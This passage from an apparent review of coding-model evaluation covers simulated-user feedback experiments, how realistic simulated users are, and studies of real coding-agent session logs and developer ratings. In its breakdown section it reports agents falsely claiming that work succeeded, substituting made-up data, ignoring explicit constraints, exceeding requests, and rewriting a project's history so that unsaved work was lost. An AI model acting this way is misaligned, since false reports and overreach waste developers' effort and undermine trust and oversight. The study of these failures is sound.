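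The table gives the share of tests passed, averaged over the models. In the self-critique condition, each model criticized its own code for five rounds, given only the short question.

| Condition | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question, one attempt | 0.335 | 0.699 | 0.714 |
| Short question, self-critique | 0.034 | 0.274 | 0.483 |
| Short question, sentence | 0.271 | 0.611 | 0.642 |
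| Short question, paragraph | 0.381 | 0.655 | 0.679 |
| Short question, code feedback | 0.428 | 0.631 | 0.759 |
| Short question, query rephrasing | 0.289 | 0.183 | 0.693 |

On LiveCodeBench, paragraph feedback closed about 90% of the gap between self-critique and the full question. On APPS, code feedback did better than the full question. But the model got only one attempt at the full question, and the simulated user knew the solution, so these results don't show that a vague request followed by comments is better than a clear request. In a sample comment on a puzzle about circular strings, the simulated user recommends dynamic programming, which is advice about method rather than a missing requirement.

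Query rephrasing did worse than self-critique on LiveCodeBench. Pan and colleagues suspect this is because the questions are newer. Most of the models had not seen the LiveCodeBench questions in training, but they may recognize a well-known APPS puzzle from a rephrased sentence and remember the rest. If so, rephrasing succeeded on APPS partly because the models remembered the puzzles.

Reka lowers the averages on ClassEval. It passed 67% of the tests with the full descriptions and 60% with rephrased ones, but only 10% to 11% with the other kinds of feedback, which looks more like a formatting problem than a failure to understand. The other nine models average 0.742 with paragraph feedback, slightly above their 0.718 with the full descriptions.

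These models recovered much better than the ones Laban and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that the simulated user knew what a correct program looked like and said what was wrong. Another is that each model saw only its latest attempt, so it had no long record of its own wrong guesses to build on.

### How far the ranking moved

To compare the models' order on the full questions with their order under feedback, Pan and colleagues add up how many places each model moved and divide by the largest total possible. For an even number of models n, with aᵢ and bᵢ as the two positions of model i, this is

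distance = 2 × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ| / n²

The distance between two rankings is 0 if they are identical and 1 if one reverses the other. For two unrelated rankings of ten models, it averages 0.66, so a typical model moves a little over three places. Pan and colleagues give 0.73, but their calculation ignores the chance that a model keeps its place. With code feedback, the distance was between 0.22 and 0.35 on the three benchmarks, so the average model moved between one and two places. Across all kinds of feedback, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.36. Feedback therefore preserved much of the order, and the top models kept their positions better than the weaker ones.

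On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, DeepSeek-V3, Sonnet and GPT-4o had the four highest scores both on the full questions and with code feedback, though in a different order. With feedback, Gemma 2 27B fell from fifth to eighth and Llama 3.1 8B rose from eighth to fifth. But less than 3 points separate fifth place from eighth under code feedback, about the standard error of a single score, so those two models could easily have finished in the opposite order.

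Some changes in the gaps between models are too large to be due to chance. On the full questions, Qwen 32B led Gemma 27B by 0.961 to 0.766. With paragraph feedback, Gemma recovered its full-question score of 0.766, but Qwen reached only 0.747. With code feedback, Qwen led by 0.712 to 0.620. So a developer who explains problems in a paragraph might find the two models equally good, while one who points to faulty lines would prefer Qwen.

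Sonnet had an advantage in this comparison because it simulated the user and was also one of the ten models. The team also kept only LiveCodeBench questions that Sonnet could solve within two attempts, because they needed a correct solution to show the simulated user.

### Errors that a program exposes and errors that a person has to notice

The self-critique scores mostly reflect missing information, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that models can't correct themselves. A model can't learn the order in which the flight attendants serve the seats from self-critique. In the AgentCoder experiment, GPT-4o had the full question and still improved only when it could revise its code using test results.

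New information can also come from sources other than a person. InterCode supplied it by running the code, and MINT, another benchmark from 2023, added feedback in ordinary language, though Pan and colleagues point out that this feedback was of only one kind. Program output is easy to get and reliable, but it exposes only certain errors. When Python reaches a call to a function that doesn't exist, such as `fuzzy_match` in the session about the customer list, it stops with an error message. A compiler for a language like Java would reject the call before the program ran. In Python, an invented function can go unnoticed for weeks if it's in code that runs only for unusual records. An invented package normally fails to install, unless someone has published a different package under that name.

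Other false claims produce no error. A model may call a real function that does something slightly different from what the model says it does, or write in a comment that the code handles duplicates when it doesn't. Good tests catch some of these mistakes, but people find others only if they know what the result should look like.

Both kinds of error appear in a study of larger programming tasks. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 55 tasks in machine learning and data science, with a second model, the "interviewer", writing hints. In one task, the program used a nonexistent image URL, which caused a 404 error when the code ran. In another, o3-mini was supposed to load a particular set of Amazon reviews, but its program read a local file instead, or used made-up data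 if there was no file. That program could run to the end and report an accuracy figure for the wrong data. The interviewer caught the substitution because it had the list of requirements and a reference solution, but a developer in a hurry might have missed it.

In the repair formula, d is close to 1 for errors that crash the program and depends on the user's knowledge and attention for other errors. As models get better at running their own code, they can fix more crashes before the user sees them. The remaining errors will then be harder to notice on average, even if there are fewer of them.

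### Hints that rescue a failed task

Static tests can make an early mistake look like a complete failure. Rontogiannis and colleagues break each task into requirements and record which ones depend on which. One task is to load a set of tweets, clean them, turn the words into vectors, train a classifier and save its accuracy. A requirement counts only if the program also meets everything it depends on:

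score = (1/m) Σ gⱼ × [all prerequisites of j met]

Here m is the number of requirements, gⱼ is 1 if the program meets requirement j and 0 otherwise, and the bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a program does everything correctly except clean the tweets. Only the loading step counts, so it scores 1/5. If a hint leads the model to fix the cleaning, the score rises to 5/5. The first score is a poor indication here of how much help the model needed.

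The hints helped some models more than others, however. With hints from GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini started poorly in some categories but finished ahead of all the other models. GPT-4.1-mini with hints only matched the older GPT-4o-mini without them, even though GPT-4.1-mini scored 24% on SWE-bench and GPT-4o-mini scored 9%. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the hints, most models gained little and GPT-4.1-mini got worse.

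Models can correct some of their static-test failures after a single remark, but whether a model can use the remark depends on the model and on who makes it. The gains were most consistent for requirements involving datasets and the software environment, where a hint can supply a missing fact. The hint to o3-mini named the library, the function, the dataset and the exact configuration to load. Experts rated 100 hints at 4.32 out of 5 on average, but few users could write such a hint without already knowing the answer.

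The grading also adds noise. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each program met its requirements, and it passed the reference solutions on only 92.6% of them. Part of the shortfall comes from datasets that are no longer available, and part from correct results that the judge rejected.

### When the feedback is wrong

Simulated users also misjudge whether code works. Pan and colleagues measured how often their feedback was right about this. Paragraph feedback was right 91% to 96% of the time, but code feedback on ClassEval was right only 77% of the time, even though the simulated user could see the correct solution.

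Models often improved after mistaken comments, and Sonnet improved as often after a mistaken paragraph as after a correct one. A comment with the wrong verdict can still contain a useful detail. The strongest models' code got worse more often after correct feedback on it than after mistaken feedback. The rounds stopped once a program passed every test, so most of the mistaken comments presumably approved broken code, which gives a model less reason to change anything. A correct complaint leads to a rewrite, which can break parts that worked.

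In response to a comment, weaker models tended to change a lot of text without changing which tests passed, while stronger models often made small edits with large effects.

### Simulated users make too few mistakes

All of this depends on a language model playing the user. A model that has processed the whole question, has access to the solution and doesn't get bored may give quite different feedback from a person. Several research teams have compared simulated feedback with human feedback.

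Chang and colleagues built a simulated user for ChatBench, where they already had real people's results on the same questions. To simulate a user, they gave GPT-4o a question and told it to get help from a chatbot before picking an answer. Before any special training, it consistently got far more questions right than people did, because it didn't reproduce their mistakes. The team then trained it on real conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and real users' accuracy on individual questions.

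| Prediction from | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training the simulated user on real conversations raised the correlation by 22 points for one model and 26 for the other. Before this training, the simulated user was a worse predictor than giving the chatbot the whole question, and even afterwards it beat the free-text score by only 4 points for Llama. Adding a simulated user therefore doesn't automatically make a benchmark more realistic.

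A larger comparison, on customer service, found the same bias toward success. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. They then ran the same agent on the same 165 tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones.

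The simulated customers made the job easier. They gave more details at once than people did and complained less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Describing these differences in a simulated user's prompt made some of its behavior more human but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7.

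Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. Their participants were also playing a role, and the agent's true success rate is uncertain. People judged that the agent succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures, and that it failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes. Some of these people may not have known which company policies the agent had to follow.

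In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too weak on hard ones. Switching the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

### Simulated developers

Simulated users behave more like real users in conversations about coding than in those about writing, but even in coding the difference is large. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 real chatbot conversations about code and 5,000 about writing. They gave each user's goal to 24 simulated users and had them repeat the conversation. A model described how each real or simulated user behaved, and the team sorted the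 descriptions into 500 groups. They then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding, while the closest simulated users, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, differed from real ones by about 0.25 on coding and 0.47 on writing. Gemini was good at asking for alternatives, rejecting solutions and pointing out errors, the behaviors that matter most for testing error correction. But it didn't write the terse, commanding messages that many real users send, and it added greetings and thanks. Many of the simulated users resembled one another, so an agent that does well with several of them hasn't necessarily passed several independent tests.

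Chat messages are only part of what developers do. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,246 developers in their code editors for three days and generated a simulated record to match each real one. About 40% of the real actions were selecting text or moving the cursor, and another 13% were switching views. The simulated developers mostly edited and navigated. Real actions came in bursts, with a tenth of a second between actions and tens of seconds between bursts, while simulated actions came about a second apart. In one real record, a developer fixing a crash opens two irrelevant files, undoes an edit and fixes the code again after a failed test. In a simulated record of a different task, the developer goes straight from opening the file to running the tests.

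The differences affected how well models learned to predict from these records what a developer was trying to do. Qwen3 8B got 2.53% of predictions right before training, 1.97% after training on simulated records and 5.84% after training on real ones. Training on simulated records and then real ones worked best, at 7.63%. Li and colleagues also suggest that simulated tests overestimate how well models predict intentions, but that is less certain, because they infer it from higher scores on other benchmarks with different tasks.

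These were simulated actions. The closest evidence on simulated complaints about code comes from recorded sessions with coding agents, and it is mixed. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, a 2026 study of developer interaction traces, a model compared simulated follow-up messages with the real developers' messages. The simulated messages contained every requirement in the real ones in 59.65% of 171 cases, and the two had nothing in common in only 10.53%. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. They picked the simulated session as the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

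A simulated developer can sound real and still react unrealistically to a new agent. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested this with 89 recorded sessions in which the developer had objected to something the agent did, such as committing a change too early. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the offending actions and another told to avoid them. If the simulated developer reacts as the real one did, the second agent should finish more of the work with fewer complaints.

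With the simulated developer from *SWE-Together*, the careful agent won 55.6% of the comparisons, which is not significantly more than half. That simulated developer works from a list of the real developer's messages, which helps explain why it sounds authentic. When no message on the list fitted what the new agent had done, the simulated developer mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on, and it did so at least once in 96% of replays.

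The simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) has a terse, demanding personality based on thousands of real messages and can inspect the agent's files. In the same test, a version that Kim and colleagues had adapted to their own tasks gave the careful agent 50.6% of the wins. In 70% of replays it asked for work that the real developer had never requested, and in 53% it raised something too early. The original may behave better than this adapted version.

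Their own simulated-user design records what the developer wanted, what counted as satisfactory, and what prompted each request. With this design, the careful agent got 66.3% of the wins, significantly more than half. But the simulated user's replies scored only 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real developer's, and 44.9 when it had to write three in a row.

### Checking the checks

Researchers often choose a simulated user because it scores well on some measure of realism. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested such measures by spoiling simulated users in ten ways. For example, they told some to approve broken work, favor a particular agent, stop early or pursue the wrong goal. They applied four sets of measures, each adapted from an earlier study. Two sets detected six of the ten faults, one detected five, and the set from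 a customer-service study detected none.

No set detected when a simulated user favored one agent, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranking. Some combined scores were higher for users that accepted broken work. The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but the team had designed them with such faults in mind.

A simulated user may rank models usefully even if it doesn't behave much like a person. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users with profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles rated AI assistants in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions, the one from *SimulatorArena* best reproduced a reference ranking of agents, but another behaved most like the real users.

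### Which simulated results depend on the user

The gains from feedback are the results most likely to be distorted by an unrealistic simulated user. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Rontogiannis and colleagues, the simulated user had a correct solution, so the scores after feedback are closer to what a model can do with an expert reviewer than with an ordinary user. The HiL-Bench results on clarifying questions have a similar weakness, since the program answering the questions supplied the right answers.

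The drop that Laban and colleagues measured may be larger or smaller than the drop in real sessions. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write like a user. When this model played the user, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They also found that better assistants make worse simulated users. Realism may not account for the whole 17-point fall, because agents in the customer-service comparison did worse with the same kind of trained user than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the trained user's trouble following the instructions for its role.

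The comparison between one message and several is more reliable, because models get the same facts in a different arrangement. A more realistic simulated user might change the size of the loss but is unlikely to eliminate it. Large differences between models are also fairly reliable. Command A and Gemini 2.5 Pro ended 36 points apart on function calls, four times the largest change that Seshadri and colleagues saw when they switched simulated users. Small changes in rank, such as those in the middle of the LiveCodeBench table, could disappear with a different simulated user.

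Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Kim and colleagues made a cheaper check for coding by replaying 58 recorded sessions to rank five models. Their ranking agreed more closely with one from real users' sessions than with the other published rankings they compared. Which model came first also depended on how the recorded developers worked, for example whether they gave details at the start or only when a particular situation came up.

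## Records of real coding sessions

The simulated developers in *SWE-Together* and *SWE-INTERACT* imitate people whose sessions with coding agents were recorded. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected those sessions in *SWE-chat* from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that saves the whole exchange and links it to the resulting commits (changes saved to a project's code). Entire also records which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions and over 229,000 user prompts from 707 public projects.

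### What developers ask for

Code benchmarks mostly grade the code a model writes, but developers often want other kinds of help. When a model sorted the SWE-chat prompts by purpose, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2%, compared with 12.1% for new code. Many prompts fit no category, partly because the model sorted each one without the surrounding conversation.

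New code is also a small part of what people ask for inside code editors. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot. Only 5.9% of the messages asked for something that didn't exist yet, while 24.8% asked for changes to code already in progress. Another 7.2% redirected the assistant when its code ran but didn't do what the developer wanted, and 24.0% reported a failure. A message could fall into more than one group.

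Even among opening messages, only 15.9% asked for something new. Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters, compared with 499 for later ones, because developers used them to explain the task and set limits. In later messages, they responded to the results. A third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer. One of these, "Nope, still gray.", makes sense only to someone who has followed the conversation. Tang, Xu and colleagues conclude that developers specify a task gradually, much as the simulated users did in the experiments by Laban and colleagues.

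When something broke, developers usually described what they saw or pasted an error log, and they rarely identified the faulty code. Few real complaints are therefore as precise as the code feedback that Pan and colleagues simulated.

Most editor sessions were short, with a median of three user messages, and 58% had three or fewer. Volunteers supplied these records, but sessions from people who hadn't volunteered were similarly short. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined usage data from 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions in one week of June 2026 and also found a median of three user messages. The mean was 6.1, compared with 6.5 in the editor study. The Copilot data contain no message text, so they can't be used to confirm what people asked for.

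The records show how much an agent does between a user's messages. The median Copilot session included 15 calls to a model, and across all sessions the agent started 87% of the calls, usually to continue after a tool returned a result. Agent benchmarks test this part of the work reasonably well.

But a short session can be part of a longer task. When developers opened a new session in the same project, their first request tended to be the same kind as their last one. Tang, Xu and colleagues think the developers were clearing the conversation rather than changing tasks. If so, they were doing something similar to the fresh start that Laban and colleagues recommend.

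### Worked examples in real prompts

Developers seldom write anything like a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The best count comes from *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?* (Della Porta, Lambiase and Palomba, 2025), which classified 12,045 prompts from developers' shared ChatGPT conversations about software.

| Type of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, no request for reasoning, no assigned role | 10,034 | 83.3% |
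| Any worked examples | 853 | 7.1% |
| Any request for step-by-step reasoning | 963 | 8.0% |
| Both examples and step-by-step reasoning | 143 | 1.2% |

The last group is included in the two before it. GPT-4o mini assigned the labels, which matched the researchers' own on 97% of a sample. The conversations come from DevGPT, a collection first published in 2023, and the developers in them typed into a chat window rather than directing an agent. Developers who use current reasoning models and agents have even less need for such prompts.

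Prompt type made no significant difference to the number of maintainability, reliability or security problems that an automatic checker found in the code. Developers chose their own prompts for their own tasks, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, but it agrees with most of them.

Examples are uncommon even in prompts that programmers write to be used repeatedly. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected about 57,600 prompts built into software on GitHub and counted the prompting techniques in them. Giving the model a role, such as expert reviewer, accounted for over 45% of the uses, while showing an example of the desired output accounted for 3.3%.

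Developers see some value in examples. In a survey reported in *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), they gave examples an average effectiveness rating of 3.6, not far below specific instructions (3.9) and background information (4.0). Role prompts, which are popular in software, got only 2.9.

A benchmark prompt with eight worked solutions is therefore very unlike what developers type, though for strong models the examples themselves usually matter little.

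### Tasks handed over to an agent

Some developers describe a task and then leave the agent to work on it alone. GitHub runs agents on its own servers for this purpose. The developer assigns an issue or writes a request, and the agent returns a pull request, a proposed set of changes for people to review. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 363,624 of these tasks from 40,565 public projects, including runs that failed. The logs are public, so the researchers didn't need volunteers.

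The agents ran 635,886 times, or about 1.75 times per task. Each run corresponds to one turn of a conversation, so the average task had less than one follow-up request, compared with about five in the Copilot sessions.

Of the tasks in the records, these are the most similar to SWE-bench. About 18% of runs began when a developer assigned an issue. If each assignment started a new task, nearly a third of the tasks began with a written issue and a codebase, as every SWE-bench task does. OpenAI's annotators removed unclear issues to make SWE-bench Verified, but nobody had done so for these tasks.

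Developers also gave feedback on this work through comments and reviews on pull requests, which triggered 42% of the runs. A benchmark that stops at the first patch leaves out this stage, in which a reviewer might ask for a smaller change or a different approach.

The low number of runs per task isn't evidence that agents usually succeed on the first attempt. When a developer doesn't follow up, the agent may have succeeded, but the developer may also have finished the task by hand or ignored the result.

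### Frequent complaints in sessions that end well

Baumann and colleagues define pushback as messages that correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Across the collection, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Yet when a model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50.

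The session about the customer list shows how these figures can occur together. Four of the developer's five messages would count as pushback: the rule about couples, the pasted error, the complaint about capital letters and the switch to a list of suspected duplicates. The definition includes new information and changes of direction, so pushback can follow work that did exactly what the user had asked. Suppose the agent wrote 100 lines, 30 of them were in its final version, and the developer replaced 3 of those by hand. Only 27% of the agent's lines would have survived, even though she got what she wanted.

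In her case, the agent itself replaced most of the lost lines. Without those lines, the survival rate is 90%. The same adjustment raises the SWE-chat figure only from 59.4% to 65.4%. Of every 100 lines that agents wrote, they replaced about 9 themselves, and developers deleted or overwrote about 31. Little of the deleted code returned in another form. A manual check of 100 deletions found no trace of the code in the final commit in 92 of them.

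The 87.5% is also less impressive than it sounds. Under the rating instructions, a score between 50 and 69 means a significant part of the work is unfinished or has a known defect. The instructions also weight the end of the session heavily, so a failure that the developer gets the agent to fix lowers the score only a little. Two people who rated the same sessions agreed only moderately (0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the worst sessions are missing, because Entire doesn't publish the log if the developer abandons everything the agent wrote.

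The pushback rate is uncertain too. The labeling model agreed with human judges on whether a message was pushback in 79% of a test sample. If the other 21% were all mistakes in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

Code that survives can still be poor. In sessions where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the committed code. A third of the findings were one kind of problem, in the settings for automated workflows, so the comparison is weak evidence about most other security flaws.

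These figures make it hard to defend the simple claim that a benchmark score shows how well an agent performs in real use. An agent that solves 95% of benchmark tasks may still need correction several times in a successful session. But none of the figures is a success rate for real use that can be compared directly with a SWE-bench score.

### How the figures changed in five months

The first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, had about a third as many sessions.

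| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions with Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Prompts about understanding code | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Prompts asking for new code | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Turns with pushback | 39% | 45.7% |
| Turns with an interruption | 5% | 4.5% |
| Agent-written lines that survived | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Sessions rated 50 or higher | 90% | 87.5% |

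The mix of requests hardly changed, although the number of projects more than tripled. The survival of agent-written code changed most, but this may not be due to better models, because the developers, projects and agents in the collection changed as well.

The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code also rose, from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. In the first release, 59.0% of agent-written lines survived in such sessions, compared with 38.2% when the agent and the developer both contributed. At those rates, the overall survival rate would have reached only 59.0% even if the agent had written nearly all the code in every session, so this shift can't fully explain the new figure of 59.4%. It could still explain a large part of the increase. People who leave the coding to an agent may keep more of its code because they check it less.

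Pushback rose between the two releases but stayed fairly stable within the second, from January to September. The increase therefore probably comes more from the added projects than from agents getting worse.

### What goes wrong between developers and agents

Developers also push back when they change their minds, so a count of pushback doesn't show how often an agent made a mistake. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistakes more directly. It covered 20,574 sessions, combining the first release of SWE-chat with a newer and larger set of exported chats like those in the editor study. A model searched each session for breakdowns, cases where the agent departed from what the developer had said or meant and the developer objected. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, which left 16,118.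 Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

They found roughly one breakdown for every 8 user turns in editors and one for every 20 on the command line, where agents tend to work more independently. More than two-thirds of the command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, whose first release reported pushback in 39% of turns. The breakdown rate is much lower partly because developers may need several messages to fix one breakdown, and partly because it excludes objections that don't clearly follow from a mistake. Agents therefore probably fail much less often than the pushback rate suggests.

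The table shows what kinds of breakdown occurred. One breakdown could have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own progress | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
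| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than it was asked to do | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Unit tests mainly address the fourth row. They would also catch some of the wrong diagnoses, since a repair aimed at the wrong cause usually fails. But code can pass every test and still violate a constraint. One developer asked for a small database change to let a column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop.

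Tests don't check whether the agent reports its work accurately either. Agents told developers that a feature worked, or that an upload had succeeded, when the next message showed otherwise. SWE-bench would mark such a patch wrong if the code failed, but it wouldn't penalize the false report, which can waste a developer's time if she believes it.

Misread requests are even harder to study when the task description is complete. In 44% of these breakdowns, the developer had left out something important and the agent made a plausible guess. One developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. Asking first would have prevented this, but Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

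The true share of faulty code is probably higher than the table shows, because developers can fix a small bug in the editor without mentioning it. They are more likely to complain when an agent ignores an instruction. Even so, a model could score much higher on tests of code correctness without preventing most of the breakdowns in the table.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns per user turn became less common overall. Among these breakdowns, the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell, while the shares of violated constraints and false progress reports rose. Each share moved the same way in editor sessions as in command-line sessions, although some of these separate trends were too weak to rule out chance. Because breakdowns became less common overall, the rising share of violated constraints doesn't mean that agents violated constraints more often than before.

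### Who fixes the breakdowns

In 90.5% of breakdowns, the developer only wasted effort or lost trust, and in 8.4% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to undo. In one of them, the agent rewrote the project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't yet saved to it.

The conversation showed a resolution in 9.33% of cases. Some of the other problems may also have been fixed, since people report failures more readily than they confirm successes. Among the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%.

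The last figure understates how often agents correct themselves. Tang, Chen and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer objected, so their data omit cases where an agent noticed a failed test and repaired its code before replying. The 91.5% shows that once a mistake had reached the developer, the fix usually depended on her saying something.

Breakdowns also tended to recur. After a session with at least one breakdown, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of another, compared with 34% after a session without any. This may be because some projects are harder, or because some developers are quicker to complain. Either way, a developer whose agent has just struggled with her project is more likely than average to see a breakdown in the next session.

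### Rejections and comparisons that the logs lack

The people in these records are not typical developers. SWE-chat and the exported chats come from users who installed a logging tool and published the results, and about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from Entire's own code. In the editor study, two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor. Private company code is missing, and agents might do worse on its old, undocumented systems or better on its well-organized ones. The Copilot data can be used to check how long sessions last, but not how often they go wrong.

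The exported chats also miss silent rejections, since a developer may undo an edit, rewrite a function or close the window without typing a complaint. They don't consistently record clicks that accept or reject code. Unnoticed mistakes produce no complaints either, so we can't use these logs to estimate the repair formula's chances of noticing a failure (d) and fixing it (r). An agent whose errors are hard to spot could even have a lower pushback rate than one whose errors are obvious.

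The logs are least useful for deciding which model is better. Tang, Chen and colleagues did not compare models, because the exported chats don't identify the model and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labelled responses in SWE-chat. AgentLogs identifies the model for about three-quarters of its runs, but nearly all of them used GitHub's own agent, and nobody assigned the tasks to models at random. If developers save their hardest problems for the model they trust most, that model will look worse than it is. A fairer comparison would give the same request to two models and let the developer choose a result, as some coding tools already do.

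## Ratings and production tasks from tools in daily use

Copilot Arena, an extension for the code editor VS Code, makes this comparison while people work. It shows the developer two stacked completions from different models. She can press Tab to accept the upper one, press Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, or ignore both and keep typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote.

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, collected 11,604 votes on ten models from 1,642 users over three months. The tool waits until both suggestions are ready and shows them in random order, so neither speed nor position should favor one model. To turn the votes into a ranking, the team gives each model i a strength βᵢ, chosen so that the formula

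P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

fits the votes as well as possible. A model whose strength is 0.4 higher than another's should win about 60% of their comparisons.

The resulting ranking was almost uncorrelated with the rankings on three static benchmarks, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench (rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10). Its correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare chat responses, was higher, at 0.62 for coding questions and 0.48 overall. Small models tended to rank higher on the static benchmarks than with users.

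A correlation of 0.10 across ten models has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.57 to 0.69, which is too wide to be conclusive. Restriction of range probably lowered the correlation too, because all ten models were strong for their time and five had similar vote results.

The votes help explain why the rankings might differ. Only 18% of the work was algorithm design, which many benchmarks emphasize. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on algorithm design with votes on websites and servers, 28 of 90 win rates changed by more than about 17 percentage points. Only 6 changed that much between Python and other languages. A Python benchmark may therefore be a reasonable guide for a Java developer, but a set of programming puzzles is a worse guide for someone building a website.

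Half of the votes came within seven seconds of the suggestions appearing, which is enough time to notice that code looks wrong but not to test it. *BigCodeArena*, a similar project for chat, lets people run both programs before voting. Two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of its comparisons and agreed with the original votes in 80.4% and 86.0% of cases (*BigCodeArena*, 2025). They agreed with each other in 83.2%, so the original voters were about as consistent with the experts as the experts were with each other, though people can prefer the same program even if it contains a bug.

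### Filling in the missing ratings

Votes on completions cover a few lines at a time. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) studies whole sessions with a coding agent, using data from over 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users of a web version of the open-source agent OpenHands. The platform randomly assigned a version of the agent to each new conversation, which is not the case in ordinary session records.

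Each time the agent stopped working, the chat window displayed a prompt for a rating from one to five stars. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating. The team's method, PULSE, predicts ratings for the rest using a statistical model trained on the rated sessions. The model uses 15 features of each session, including the tone and number of the user's messages, the type of task, signs that the agent had misunderstood, and whether anyone pushed the code to the project's shared repository.

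Simply averaging the predictions would carry over any mistakes in them. PULSE instead starts with the real ratings and uses the predictions only for a correction:

estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the real ratings average 4.1, and the predictions average 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.8 for unrated ones. The rated sessions look slightly better than the unrated ones, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate drops to 4.0. If every prediction were 0.3 stars too high, the difference in brackets would still be −0.2, so the estimate wouldn't change.

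If rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, the bracket averages zero over many samples, however bad the predictor is. It removes some chance variation from the estimate without biasing it. The data determine λ, which should be near zero when the predictions are useless.

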